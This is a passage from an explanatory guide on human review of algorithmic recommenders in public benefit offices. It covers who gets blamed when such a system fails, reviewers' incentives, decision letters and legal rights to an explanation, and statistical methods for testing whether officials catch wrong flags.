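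The office can reduce the imbalance by looking for mistaken acceptances. If supervisors' checks raised the share of these discovered to one in five, the certainty an official needs before overriding would fall to 71%. If the office found the same share of both kinds of mistake, it would fall to 50%. But officials would then have more to fear overall. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify their actions can make people more attentive but also more stressed, and that officials who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding. It would be fairer to judge an override by what the official could have known at the time, and to issue no reprimand if she had checked the evidence.

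### Why blame falls on the nearest person

Fear of blame is reasonable if organisations tend to blame the person who made the last decision, as Elish (2019) argues they do in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator can similarly take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

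One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

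Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers of the control room, and from managers who had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and kept the reactor running. The designers and managers had at least as much control over what happened, although they weren't operating the reactor that night.

In a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), she discusses the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and gives a reason for this pattern that applies directly to public offices. Regulators certify autopilots and pilots, but nobody certifies how the two work together. If that interaction causes an accident while the autopilot is working as certified, the pilot is the only one left to blame. A council that has an accuracy report for its recommender and an official's signature on every refusal is in much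 the same position. If the cleaner wins an appeal, the accuracy report will still be correct, and the signature will identify an official who had her bank statements on file, without recording that the official had three minutes to review the case.

Suppliers can benefit from this too. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that promises of a "human in the loop" shift liability to users and contractors, while providers disclaim responsibility for later harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, though often not the most culpable.

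The four conditions can help decide who deserves blame. In Sterz and colleagues' account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and more than one person can be. An official who had three minutes and an unexplained score was not responsible in this sense, but the manager who set the time limit, knowing its effect, probably was. An official who had 20 minutes, the right documents and her manager's support, but didn't open the bank statements, was also responsible.

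Officials may also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. This result concerns how participants felt and doesn't establish that they oversaw the system less well. But officials who don't regard a decision as their own have less reason to look for facts that might change it.

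### Reviewers whose employer earns from refusals

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, began a programme called WISeR in six states on 1 January 2026. Contractors use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as some knee operations, before Medicare pays for them. When the federal agency that runs Medicare announced the programme in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. The contractors supply these clinicians and receive a share of the money that the reviews save.

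The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece by the writer and entrepreneur Reuben Steiger, describes this as a system that profits from refusals. If a contractor received 10% of the savings on a US$6,000 operation (an invented rate and price), it would earn US$600 for refusing the operation and nothing for approving it. A clinician may have the expertise, information and authority she needs, yet work for a company that loses money whenever she approves a doubtful request. This arrangement rewards refusals specifically, unlike Robodebt's targets, which rewarded quantity.

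Medicare has reasons to check these treatments. It usually pays doctors for each procedure, which gives them an incentive to perform more, and unnecessary operations harm patients and waste money. The agency also said it would adjust the contractors' payments for the quality of their reviews. Steiger's article is evidence of a bad incentive but not of its effects, because it gives no refusal rates or examples of wrongly refused treatment under WISeR.

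The effects will depend on details that a promise of clinician review leaves open. One is whether a contractor must return its payment and also pay a penalty when a patient successfully appeals. If it only had to return the US$600, it would lose nothing by refusing wrongly, and it would keep the payment whenever a patient didn't appeal. Another is whether clinicians' pay or workload depends on how often they refuse. A flat fee per review would remove the direct reward for refusal but encourage contractors to rush, so Medicare would still have to check both approvals and refusals.

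### Software that limits the reasons an official can record

The design of an ordinary form can also take away officials' ability to disagree. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) describes eCAT, the software that examiners must use for initial decisions on American disability benefits. It takes them through a five-step test in a fixed order, with required fields on each screen, and then generates the official explanation of the decision. Judges rely on that explanation if an applicant challenges the result.

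eCAT affects which arguments an examiner can make at the five steps set out in law, though it doesn't change the steps themselves. In one update, the Social Security Administration blocked examiners from using a particular rule to direct a decision, without amending the regulation that contains the rule. The agency wanted to prevent examiners from applying the rule by accident, and the change may well have spared some applicants a wrong decision. But an examiner who thought the rule applied could no longer say so, and a judge who later read the file would have no way of knowing that the software had blocked it.

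Under the four conditions, this is a loss of causal power that leaves no trace, because the examiner appears to have considered the case and found no argument of that kind. It also makes blaming her more plausible, since the explanation is issued as her own.

Talbert admits that eCAT is a less clear case than the risk-assessment tool used by US immigration enforcement. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations that tool could make about detained people, and one study estimated that this halved releases. Talbert has no comparable figure for eCAT, so it is unclear how many decisions the form has changed. He proposes that agencies disclose such design choices and, if a change substantially affects outcomes or the available lines of reasoning, consider whether they must first consult the public. A simpler precaution in the housing-benefit office would be to add an "other reason" option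 to every list and a free-text field that appears in full in the final record. Managers could read these entries monthly to find out what the form leaves out.

### Measures for the office

EDPS addresses most of its advice to organisations, on the ground that individual officials can't create the four conditions alone. In September 2025 it proposed five organisational measures:

- Give reviewers stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours.
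- Allow enough time for the kind of judgement the case requires.
- Treat review as a real safeguard, so that nobody fears punishment for an override.
- After a failure, look for its causes in the whole system instead of blaming the reviewer.
- Train reviewers for the task and support them in it.

The EDPS points to social media moderators, whose employers often give them seconds to judge disturbing material and no mental health support. Tired or distressed people are less able to stay attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, recommends making reviewing stimulating work that people find meaningful and can do with some independence. In the housing-benefit office, an official who spends all day on flagged cases could instead spend half of it on ordinary applications, which would also remind her what honest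 applications look like.

The EDPS wants reviewers to train on cases the system got wrong, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Reviewers should also learn which kind of mistake is worse in their field, which might be a wrong refusal in a benefit office or a missed tumour in a cancer clinic. If a decision has no objectively correct answer, they need criteria for a good decision, which the Polish caseworkers never had.

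EDPS also suggests having a second person review critical decisions. If the housing-benefit officials caught 80% of the wrong flags and wrongly overrode 10% of the correct ones, they would uphold 480 flags, of which 120 are wrong. Reviewing all 480 again at 20 minutes each would take 160 hours. If the second official also caught 80% of the wrong flags, only 24 would remain. That is optimistic, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things, and the second official may simply trust the first. EDPS mentions a version in which the two decide without seeing each other's answer, which prevents the second official from relying on the first, but they may still miss the same things.

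None of these measures will work if the organisation prefers the wrong decision. Like the hiring and lending staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, officials may put their employer's interests first, even when nobody has spelled those interests out. If a manager promises that staff won't be penalised for overrides, but asks in every meeting why the refusal rate has fallen, they will infer that she wants more refusals. Her promise would be more convincing if she removed refusals and recovered money from appraisals, and published examples of overrides that prevented wrong refusals. She could also give officials a written right to hold a case back when they haven't had time to review it. That right would cost the office money in busy weeks, so someone more senior would have to guarantee it.

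## Giving reasons to the person affected and reviewing the decision on request

The cleaner knows that she lost a client last winter and that she still lives in the same flat. Her file doesn't record the lost client, and the population register lists her as having moved in March. The recommender and the official can't learn these facts from the data they have, however long the official spends on her file. She is unlikely to volunteer them unless the office tells her what it relied on.

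Sometimes every fact in the file is correct, but only the applicant knows what it means. Two staff members of South Africa's Centre for Applied Legal Studies, writing in Daily Maverick, imagine an unemployed person whose bank account receives money from friends and relatives for an aunt's funeral. Soon afterwards the person applies for a social grant, and the software refuses it because of the deposits. The bank's figures are accurate, but they don't show what the money was for.

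### Two letters to the cleaner

Suppose the official takes the £20,000 in the cleaner's tax record as her income and refuses the claim, because the limit for her household is £18,500. The office could send her this:

> We cannot approve your application for housing benefit because we found that the information you provided does not meet our verification requirements. If you disagree, you can request a review through our online portal within 30 days.

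She can't tell which information the letter means. She may guess that a document went missing and send her tenancy agreement again, and the reviewer will then find the same tax record and confirm the refusal. A usable letter would be longer:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit from 1 June 2026 because we put your income at £20,000 a year. The limit for your household is £18,500. The £20,000 comes from your tax record for 2023–24. You put £17,000 on your form, but we had no accounts or bank statements from you, so we used the tax record. A computer program picked your claim for checking because the two income figures differ, you are self-employed, and the population register shows that you moved on 4 March. This does not mean that you did anything wrong. An official, Ms Hall, then read your file and made the decision. If you earned £18,500 or less in the past 12 months, you should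 qualify. Bank statements or invoices can show this. Please also tell us if anything in this letter is wrong, even if you can't prove it. To ask us to change the decision, phone the number above, write to us, or come to the town hall by 30 June. A different official will look at your claim. She can accept new evidence and pay you from 1 June. If you can't pay your rent in the meantime, ask us about a hardship payment.

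This letter states the decision, the facts behind it and their sources, the recommender's role, what would change the result, and how to reach someone who can change it. The cleaner can see that the tax figure is two years old, and she knows which papers to send. If the letter left out the source, she would know only that the office had the wrong income, and she might waste weeks arguing with the wrong agency.

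The condition in the fourth paragraph concerns the decision, not the score. The official has since refused her for earning too much, so she needs to know how to show that she didn't. Learning what would have prevented the flag wouldn't help her do that.

### Reasons for officials and reasons for applicants

If an office pasted the official's screen into the letter, some of the information would be useless to the cleaner. A warning that six in ten flags are wrong helps an official keep an open mind, but the cleaner can't learn from it what to send. Similarly, an official who knows about the 20 points for self-employment can discount them, but the cleaner can hardly dispute that she is self-employed.

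The house move, by contrast, looks to the official like a valid entry in a reliable register, but the cleaner can see at once that it is false. A counterfactual written for the official would leave the move out, but the letter should include it, since the office can't know in advance which of its facts are wrong. A letter can't list every input when there are 60, as in Estonia's employment tool, so the office could include the main facts and offer the full list on request.

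### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation of this kind. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what people in her position can demand.

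An expert for the Vienna court that referred the case thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that, however complicated the system, she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to understand which data the agency had used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

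The court reasoned from the purpose of the right. People may contest an automated decision and give their view of it, but they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

An explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a fluent paragraph that a language model wrote afterwards, with no connection to the calculation, would probably not meet the requirement. But a short explanation is harder to check than a formula. CK had reason to doubt hers only because her good rating was inconsistent with the refusal. Someone given a false but consistent explanation would have no such reason.

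Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country can't decide every case in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A supplier therefore can't refuse all disclosure by calling its recommender proprietary. The procedure is slow. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision.

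### Article 86 and the cases it leaves out

The ruling concerns decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated ones. If an official really decides the cleaner's claim, she may need Article 86 of the AI Act instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a body bases the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

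BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard should also guide Article 86, because both rights are meant to let people challenge a decision. It calls for guidelines that encourage organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request and require them to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. Explaining without a request would help most in a benefit office, where many applicants have never heard of either law.

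The cleaner could fall between the two rights. If staff wrote the points table by hand, it probably isn't AI under the Act, and if an official properly reviewed her case, the decision wasn't solely automated. She could still ask for her personal data and have mistakes corrected, but for the reasons she would depend on ordinary administrative law. An office that sends everyone the longer letter doesn't have to work out which right applies. (Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the oversight duties that lawmakers postponed to December 2027, so an office should check the start date before assuming that it can wait.)

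### Whether explanations help people cheat

Agencies often object that explaining a fraud model teaches people to evade it, and for some details this is true. The housing-benefit office adds 30 points only if the stated income differs from the tax record by more than 10%. Someone who earns £20,000 and knows this could state £18,000 to get below the £18,500 limit without receiving the 30 points. The office therefore has good reason to keep the 10% threshold secret.

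The objection is much weaker for the other inputs. Nobody will give up a business to avoid 20 points, and telling people that the office compares their form with the tax record may even deter some from lying. For each input, the office could ask whether an applicant could change it without losing much and without the office noticing. If not, keeping the input secret protects very little. Rudin's reply that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed applies better to these inputs than to the 10% margin. Any office that compares two income figures needs some such margin.

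The office can also disclose only part of the model. The longer letter gives the cleaner the facts and their sources but no points, margin or threshold. This hardly disadvantages her, because she can correct her income without knowing that the mismatch counted for 30 points. An office could withhold a fact that would expose a current investigation, such as a tip from a neighbour, and release it once the investigation ends. It could also show the whole model to a court, regulator or independent auditor, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets.

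Each of these has a drawback. The cleaner can't discover from her own facts that the office flags self-employed people too readily, so the outsider who sees the full model has to look for such patterns. Partial disclosure also reveals more as letters accumulate. If a welfare adviser collects fifty letters, and the mismatch appears as a reason in every case above 10% and in none below it, the adviser can work out the margin. An office that also checks some claims at random loses less from this, because it may still check a claim that stays under the margin.

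### South Africa's R370 grant

South Africa's government treats appeals as the remedy for a rough first check of applications for its Social Relief of Distress grant, but doesn't let applicants explain themselves. The grant began in May 2020, during the pandemic, and now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with little or no income. Applicants fill in an online form. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then compares their details with government databases and has banks check how much money came into their accounts. The income limit is R624 a month.

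The bank check couldn't distinguish wages from funeral money. The form asked how much applicants had received in the past month, including gifts. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank check overrode the databases when the two disagreed. A refused applicant could appeal to a tribunal, but only online, and could not add evidence that was missing from the application. Someone with R900 of funeral money in the bank therefore could not tell the tribunal what it was for.

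Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* adds that applicants must appeal separately for each month refused, and that an answer can take 60 to 90 days. A person refused three months in a row would have to file three appeals, each over a monthly grant of R370.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the system in court. The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available and the online form as a protection against fraud. It argued that appeals would correct wrongful exclusions, and that the rules could change to admit new evidence. It also warned that ignoring gifts and loans could cost up to R60 billion a year.

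In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment of 23 January 2025, Judge Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but not ones meant to save money by excluding eligible people (Twala, 2025). He held that income means money a person receives regularly, from work or investments, and excludes one-off payments. He found the online-only application unfair to people without smartphones or a connection. He sided with the state on the form's questions, which he thought legitimate as long as the agency disregarded money that wasn't income or regular support. According to the legal scholar Gaffley, the court also struck down the regulations that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

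The state had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Twala wanted a complete rehearing with new evidence, but he didn't accept that a better appeal would make up for the online-only process, because waiting for it to be heard would still harm the applicant. Even a correct decision is much less useful to a person who needs the money for food if it comes three months late.

It is hard to tell how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, but the new regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (a settlement later raised it to R624), so the automated checks can't account for the whole fall. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the two organisations' own figures of a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. The rejection rate is very weak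 evidence that nearly all the refusals were right, because a tribunal that consults the same records and can't consider anything new will usually reach the same answer.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when the social development department told Parliament that it couldn't finalise a permanent replacement for the grant until the court did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people were receiving the grant.

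### Who asks for a review

Even a well-designed appeal corrects only the cases that people bring. Suppose the housing-benefit office wrongly refuses 120 people in a year. Forty of them have a welfare adviser, and 18 of those ask for a review. Of the 80 without one, six ask. If reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, 19 people get their money and 101 don't. A clearer letter that doubled the number of requests would bring the corrections to about 38, which is a real gain but still less than a third of the mistakes. (All these figures are invented.)

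Three-quarters of the people who asked for a review had an adviser, but two-thirds of those wrongly refused had none. The office would mostly hear from people who could put their case well, and might conclude that its letters were easy to understand. People who don't ask may not have understood the letter, may be ill, or may fear that a complaint will bring more investigation. Appeals are therefore also a skewed sample for judging the recommender.

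Some people can't apply at all, so they have no decision to appeal against. In South Africa, the two organisations estimate that the online-only system shuts out roughly 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

The office can reduce these problems without waiting for more requests. It could send the longer letter as a proposal two weeks before the decision, so that the cleaner can reply before she misses her rent. This would delay some decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as an admission, and the office must not do the same. When a review succeeds, the office could look for other people with the same problem. If the cleaner's tax record was too old, so were the records of other applicants refused on 2023–24 figures, and an official can reopen their cases without a request.

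A right of appeal may do little to reassure people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human official's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of a wrong refusal. Many accepted small losses in accuracy for speed, but people on benefits were clearly more reluctant than others. Telling some British participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

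The surveys used hypothetical claims and measured trust, but they didn't test whether the appeal would have worked. An appeal might correct many mistakes without improving anyone's opinion of the system, and benefit recipients may distrust a promised appeal because they know how much effort a real one takes.

The researchers also asked each group to guess the other's views. People who weren't on benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when they could earn a bonus for guessing correctly. Recipients guessed the other group's views more accurately. Most people who design benefit letters have probably not lived on benefits recently, so they are poor judges of what an applicant will understand or dare to dispute. The office should show drafts to recipients and ask them what they would do next. If several of them would send the tenancy agreement again, it should rewrite the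 letter.

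## Testing whether the review works, and when to stop

A public body can train its officials, give them more time and rewrite its letters, and still not know whether the officials catch wrong recommendations. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it is weak evidence of whether they do. Suppose two housing-benefit offices each receive 1,000 flags a year, of which 600 are wrong and 400 are right. Officials in each office reject 400 flags, so both offices have an override rate of 40%.

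| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected | 360 of 600 | 240 of 600 |
| Right flags rejected | 40 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Override rate | 40% | 40% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Wrongful override rate | 10% | 40% |

Office A's officials can tell wrong flags from right ones, although they miss 240 of the wrong ones. Office B's officials do no better than chance. They leave 120 more honest people under suspicion than Office A's officials do, and clear 120 more people whose claims contain errors.

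The override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = share of flags that are wrong × catch rate + share that are right × wrongful override rate

For Office A, this is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. A change in the flags can therefore change the rate, even if the officials work exactly as before.

A catch rate can mislead too. If Office B's manager told staff to reject seven flags in ten at random, their catch rate and wrongful override rate would both rise to 70%, putting their catch rate above Office A's. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a theory that separates how well people can recognise a fault from how readily they report one. The gap between the catch rate and the wrongful override rate roughly measures how well reviewers recognise faults. It is 50 points in Office A and zero in Office B.

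An office can calculate these rates only if it knows which flags were wrong.

### A trial without consequences

Before launch, officials can review flags on old applications that investigators have already examined, so their answers affect nobody. Amsterdam's first test of Smart Check also had no consequences for applicants, but it mainly tested the model. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests having staff oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether the staff notice and correct faulty outputs. The office could also compare designs by giving half the officials a list of points and the other half links to documents.

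Reviewing 300 old files at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. The trial shows whether officials can catch errors in reasonable conditions, but not whether they will in a busy week. People who know they are in a trial probably read more carefully than usual, so a poor result is stronger evidence than a good one.

### Planted errors

After launch, the office can mix test cases with known errors into the ordinary queue. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed them. A benefit office could copy a closed file, change the personal details and add a flag based on an outdated tax record.

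The number of test cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a rate p and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence:

number of cases = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

If the catch rate is near 60%, the office needs about 92 wrong flags to estimate it to within 10 points (3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01), or about 369 to estimate it to within 5 points. The test also needs correct flags to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. If that rate is near 10%, about 138 correct flags are enough to estimate it to within 5 points. Reviewing 92 wrong and 138 correct flags would take 77 hours.

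The 92 cases give a figure only for the whole office, and only if many officials share them. To judge one official with the same precision, the office would have to give that official 92 wrong cases. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the real margin for the office is somewhat wider than 10 points.

The choice of errors in a test can matter more than the number of cases. Suppose a third of the office's wrong flags come from mistakes that show in the file, such as typing errors, and officials catch 90% of these. The rest come from faults that are harder to see, and officials catch 30% of those. They catch 50% of wrong flags overall, but a test made up entirely of typing errors would give a rate of 90%. The office should build the test from copies of wrong flags it has found, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Even then, the test will leave out any kind of error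 that nobody has discovered.

The software has to remove each test case before it triggers a payment or a letter. Officials should know that test cases will appear, though not when, and managers should keep the results out of appraisals. Otherwise staff may reasonably see the tests as traps.

### Second opinions and audits

A second official can decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. This may reveal kinds of errors that nobody thought to include in a test with planted errors. A disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong, so someone has to investigate it. The office should also investigate some cases where the two agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

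*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If the office also audits overrides, it can estimate both rates from real cases. In Office A, investigators would find that about 40 of every 100 upheld flags were wrong, and about 90 of every 100 rejected flags. Officials upheld 600 flags and rejected 400, so they missed about 240 wrong flags and caught about 360, a catch rate of 60%. In Office B, investigators would find that about 60 of every 100 flags were wrong among both upheld and rejected flags.

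Such an audit takes 600 hours if it involves 200 full investigations of three hours each, and some people whom the office has already cleared must answer questions again. The audit also comes after the decisions have taken effect. EDPS adds that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

### Showing the recommendation in some cases only

An office may have a good catch rate and still make worse decisions than it would without the recommender. To find out, it can show officials the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and compare those decisions with the rest.

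Imai and colleagues found no gain in accuracy in their bail trial. The interim data cover 1,891 hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden, and in about 25% when the judge could see it.

These figures show that an agreement rate is easy to misread. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75% of cases when the judge saw it and in 70% when the judge did not. Someone who knew only the first figure might have suspected deference. Spain's VioGén auditors found 95% agreement, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often officers choose the same risk level unaided.

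The method works only if showing the judge the recommendation affects the outcome solely through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants about the recommendation and they behaved differently as a result.

A benefit office would also need about 900 cases in each group, or nearly two years of flags, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 15%. Several offices that use the same software could share a trial. Some applicants will get the worse procedure, but nobody knows before the trial which one that is. If early results clearly show which is better, the office should stop the trial.

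### Unflagged cases and appeals

The office should also repeat its random check of 500 unflagged applications each year, which takes 167 hours at 20 minutes per application. If it finds 17 errors one year and 35 the next, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the recommender is probably missing more errors.

Appeals are easy to count, and each successful one usually identifies a mistake and its cause. They can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because so few people appeal. The number of appeals may fall because decisions have improved or because the decision letter has become less helpful. Appeals are most useful when somebody reads them together. Ten successful appeals about the same year's tax records would point to a fault in the data, but ten caseworkers handling one appeal each would see only a single error.

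### Counting errors by group

Office A could catch 60% of its wrong flags overall and still treat groups very unequally. Suppose 450 of its wrong flags concern citizens and 150 concern migrants, and officials catch 315 of those concerning citizens and 45 of those concerning migrants. The total is still 360 out of 600, but the catch rate is 70% for citizens and 30% for migrants.

A test with 92 wrong cases in the same proportions would include only 23 migrants, and the margin of error for them would be about 19 points. The office would need about 80 wrong cases involving migrants to reduce that margin to 10 points. It could also make pairs of test files that differ only in the applicant's surname and give the two versions to different officials. It should also calculate the wrongful override rate separately for each group, because officials may be too lenient with one group as well as too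 harsh with another.

### When the right answer is uncertain

Two experienced investigators may disagree about whether £200 a month from a brother counts as income. The office can have them judge every test flag independently and then report the officials' catch rate as a range. Suppose the investigators agree that 50 flags are wrong and disagree about another ten. If officials reject 30 of the 50 and two of the ten, their catch rate is between 52% and 62%, depending on which of the disputed flags are wrong. Many disputed flags would suggest that the office's rules are unclear, which more reviewing won't fix.

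Fairness is harder to test because its definitions conflict, as Smart Check's results did. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that this leaves testers without a clear right answer. The office has to choose and defend a definition before it sees the results.

### What to log

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, ask agencies to track when, why and for whom staff change the software's result. Their report comes from two American organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. To calculate the rates and trace their causes, the housing-benefit office would log:

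- the score, the facts behind it, and the versions of the recommender and the screen
- which documents the official opened, and for how long
- the decision and the reason for it, whether the official agreed or not
- the result of any later appeal, audit or second opinion
- the applicant's group, where the law allows the office to record it
- whether the file was a test case

The report advises senior staff to investigate if overrides suddenly drop. The log could show that the drop began the day after a software update. The flags may have become more accurate, or the officials may have become less careful. If the officials still catch 60% of planted errors and still wrongly reject 10% of correct flags, better flags are the likelier explanation.

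How long a file was open is weak evidence of review, since an official can leave it open without reading it. If managers used this measure to rank staff, some would learn to leave files open unread.

### Changing data and lost skill

A good test result goes out of date. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat tests, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. Agencies can plant test cases all year, and it would be sensible to repeat the larger tests after any major change to the law, the model or the screen reviewers use.

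Suppose the tax office starts sending monthly income figures and the recommender begins to flag seasonal workers. Wrong flags rise from 60% to 75% of the total. Office A's officials still catch 60% of the wrong flags and wrongly reject 10% of the correct ones, so their override rate rises to 47.5%. A manager who watched only that rate might accuse them of leniency, even though the number of honest people left under suspicion had grown from 240 to 300. The office therefore needs to track the share of flags that are wrong, as well as how often officials catch wrong flags and reject correct ones.

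Officials can also lose the skill of finding errors unaided. To detect this, the office could give them similar files without scores each year and compare the results. Deciding a few real cases each month without the recommender would also keep each official in practice. A fall in unaided performance is a warning even if aided performance stays the same, because the office may have to switch the software off.

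### When to change the review and when to stop

| Test result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some officials catch far fewer errors than colleagues on similar test files | Training, workload or fatigue | Retrain those officials and check their workload |
| Officials catch fewer errors with the explanation than without it | The explanation distracts or persuades them | Change the explanation |
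| Officials find errors after the harm is done, or most errors are in unflagged cases | They look too late or at the wrong files | Move the checkpoint |
| The same kind of wrong flag keeps returning | The model or its data | Correct the fault and suspend those flags meanwhile |
| After these changes, officials still can't tell wrong flags from right ones, one group still bears far more uncaught errors, or decisions are worse than without the recommender | Review can't make up for the recommender's faults | Withdraw the recommender |

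Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the hypothetical example of software that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could correct each decision, but senior staff should correct the software. Otherwise, a patient's care would depend on getting an attentive caseworker.

The office should set its limits before it sees any results, because an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight, as Langer, Lazar and Baum warn. It might decide to investigate if officials catch fewer than half of 92 planted errors, and to suspend the recommender if this happens again in the next test. If officials' true catch rate were 60%, a result that low would occur by chance in about one test in fifty. The office should stop the system immediately after some discoveries, such as a database fault that supplies false incomes.

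Someone also needs the power to stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an example in which software transcribes what applicants say and evaluates them, and the transcription makes more errors for some people than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Staff who oversee the whole system and staff who oversee compliance can each warn colleagues and stop the evaluation software. A housing-benefit official who sees the same mistake for the tenth time should be able to reach someone with that power the same day.

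Stopping is realistic only if the office can work without the recommender. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to keep enough staff to decommission a system and to have procedures for returning quickly to a human-only process. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming applicants eligible when oversight falls behind and delays decisions. This would produce some wrong payments, but the agency would bear the cost of its own staff shortage. Withdrawing the recommender doesn't correct earlier decisions, so the office would also have to reopen refusals that relied on the faulty flags.

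### What outsiders can learn from a register

Many Dutch public bodies list their algorithms in public registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examined one city's entry for Avola, the benefits tool, with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. According to the entry, the city had assessed the tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights. The entry left out who had taken part in the assessments and what they had found, and the group couldn't tell whether the assessments covered the current version of the software.

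The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of violations, but also no error figures. According to the document, errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a number, outsiders cannot check whether the errors are marginal. The supplier may have tested Avola well without the city reporting it.

Participants also couldn't see how much time caseworkers had or what happened when they disagreed with Avola. The city passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the researchers worry that nobody may combine them to look for patterns, though they did not observe this failure. The study covers only one tool in one city. It also cites research which found that keeping a register pushes organisations to take stock of their systems and risks, a benefit worth having even if citizens learn little from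 the entries.

Test results would make a register much more informative. An entry could read: "In spring 2026, ten officials reviewed 92 wrong and 138 correct test flags. They rejected 60% of the wrong ones (margin of error 10 points) and 10% of the correct ones (margin of error 5 points)." It could also give the results for each group and say what the office changed afterwards. The office could still make its results look better by choosing easy cases, so an outside auditor should be able to inspect the cases.

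Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want agencies to publish how systems perform for different groups, and to tell people by post about errors that may have affected them. They want benefit recipients to take part from the planning stage, with pay that doesn't count against their benefits. An oversight body that recipients can join should at least have the power to obtain information from agencies and contractors, because a register contains only what the agency chooses to publish. These recommendations draw on a workshop and earlier research, and they acknowledge that existing studies don't establish which oversight techniques work best in benefits programs.

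### Whether the law should require tests

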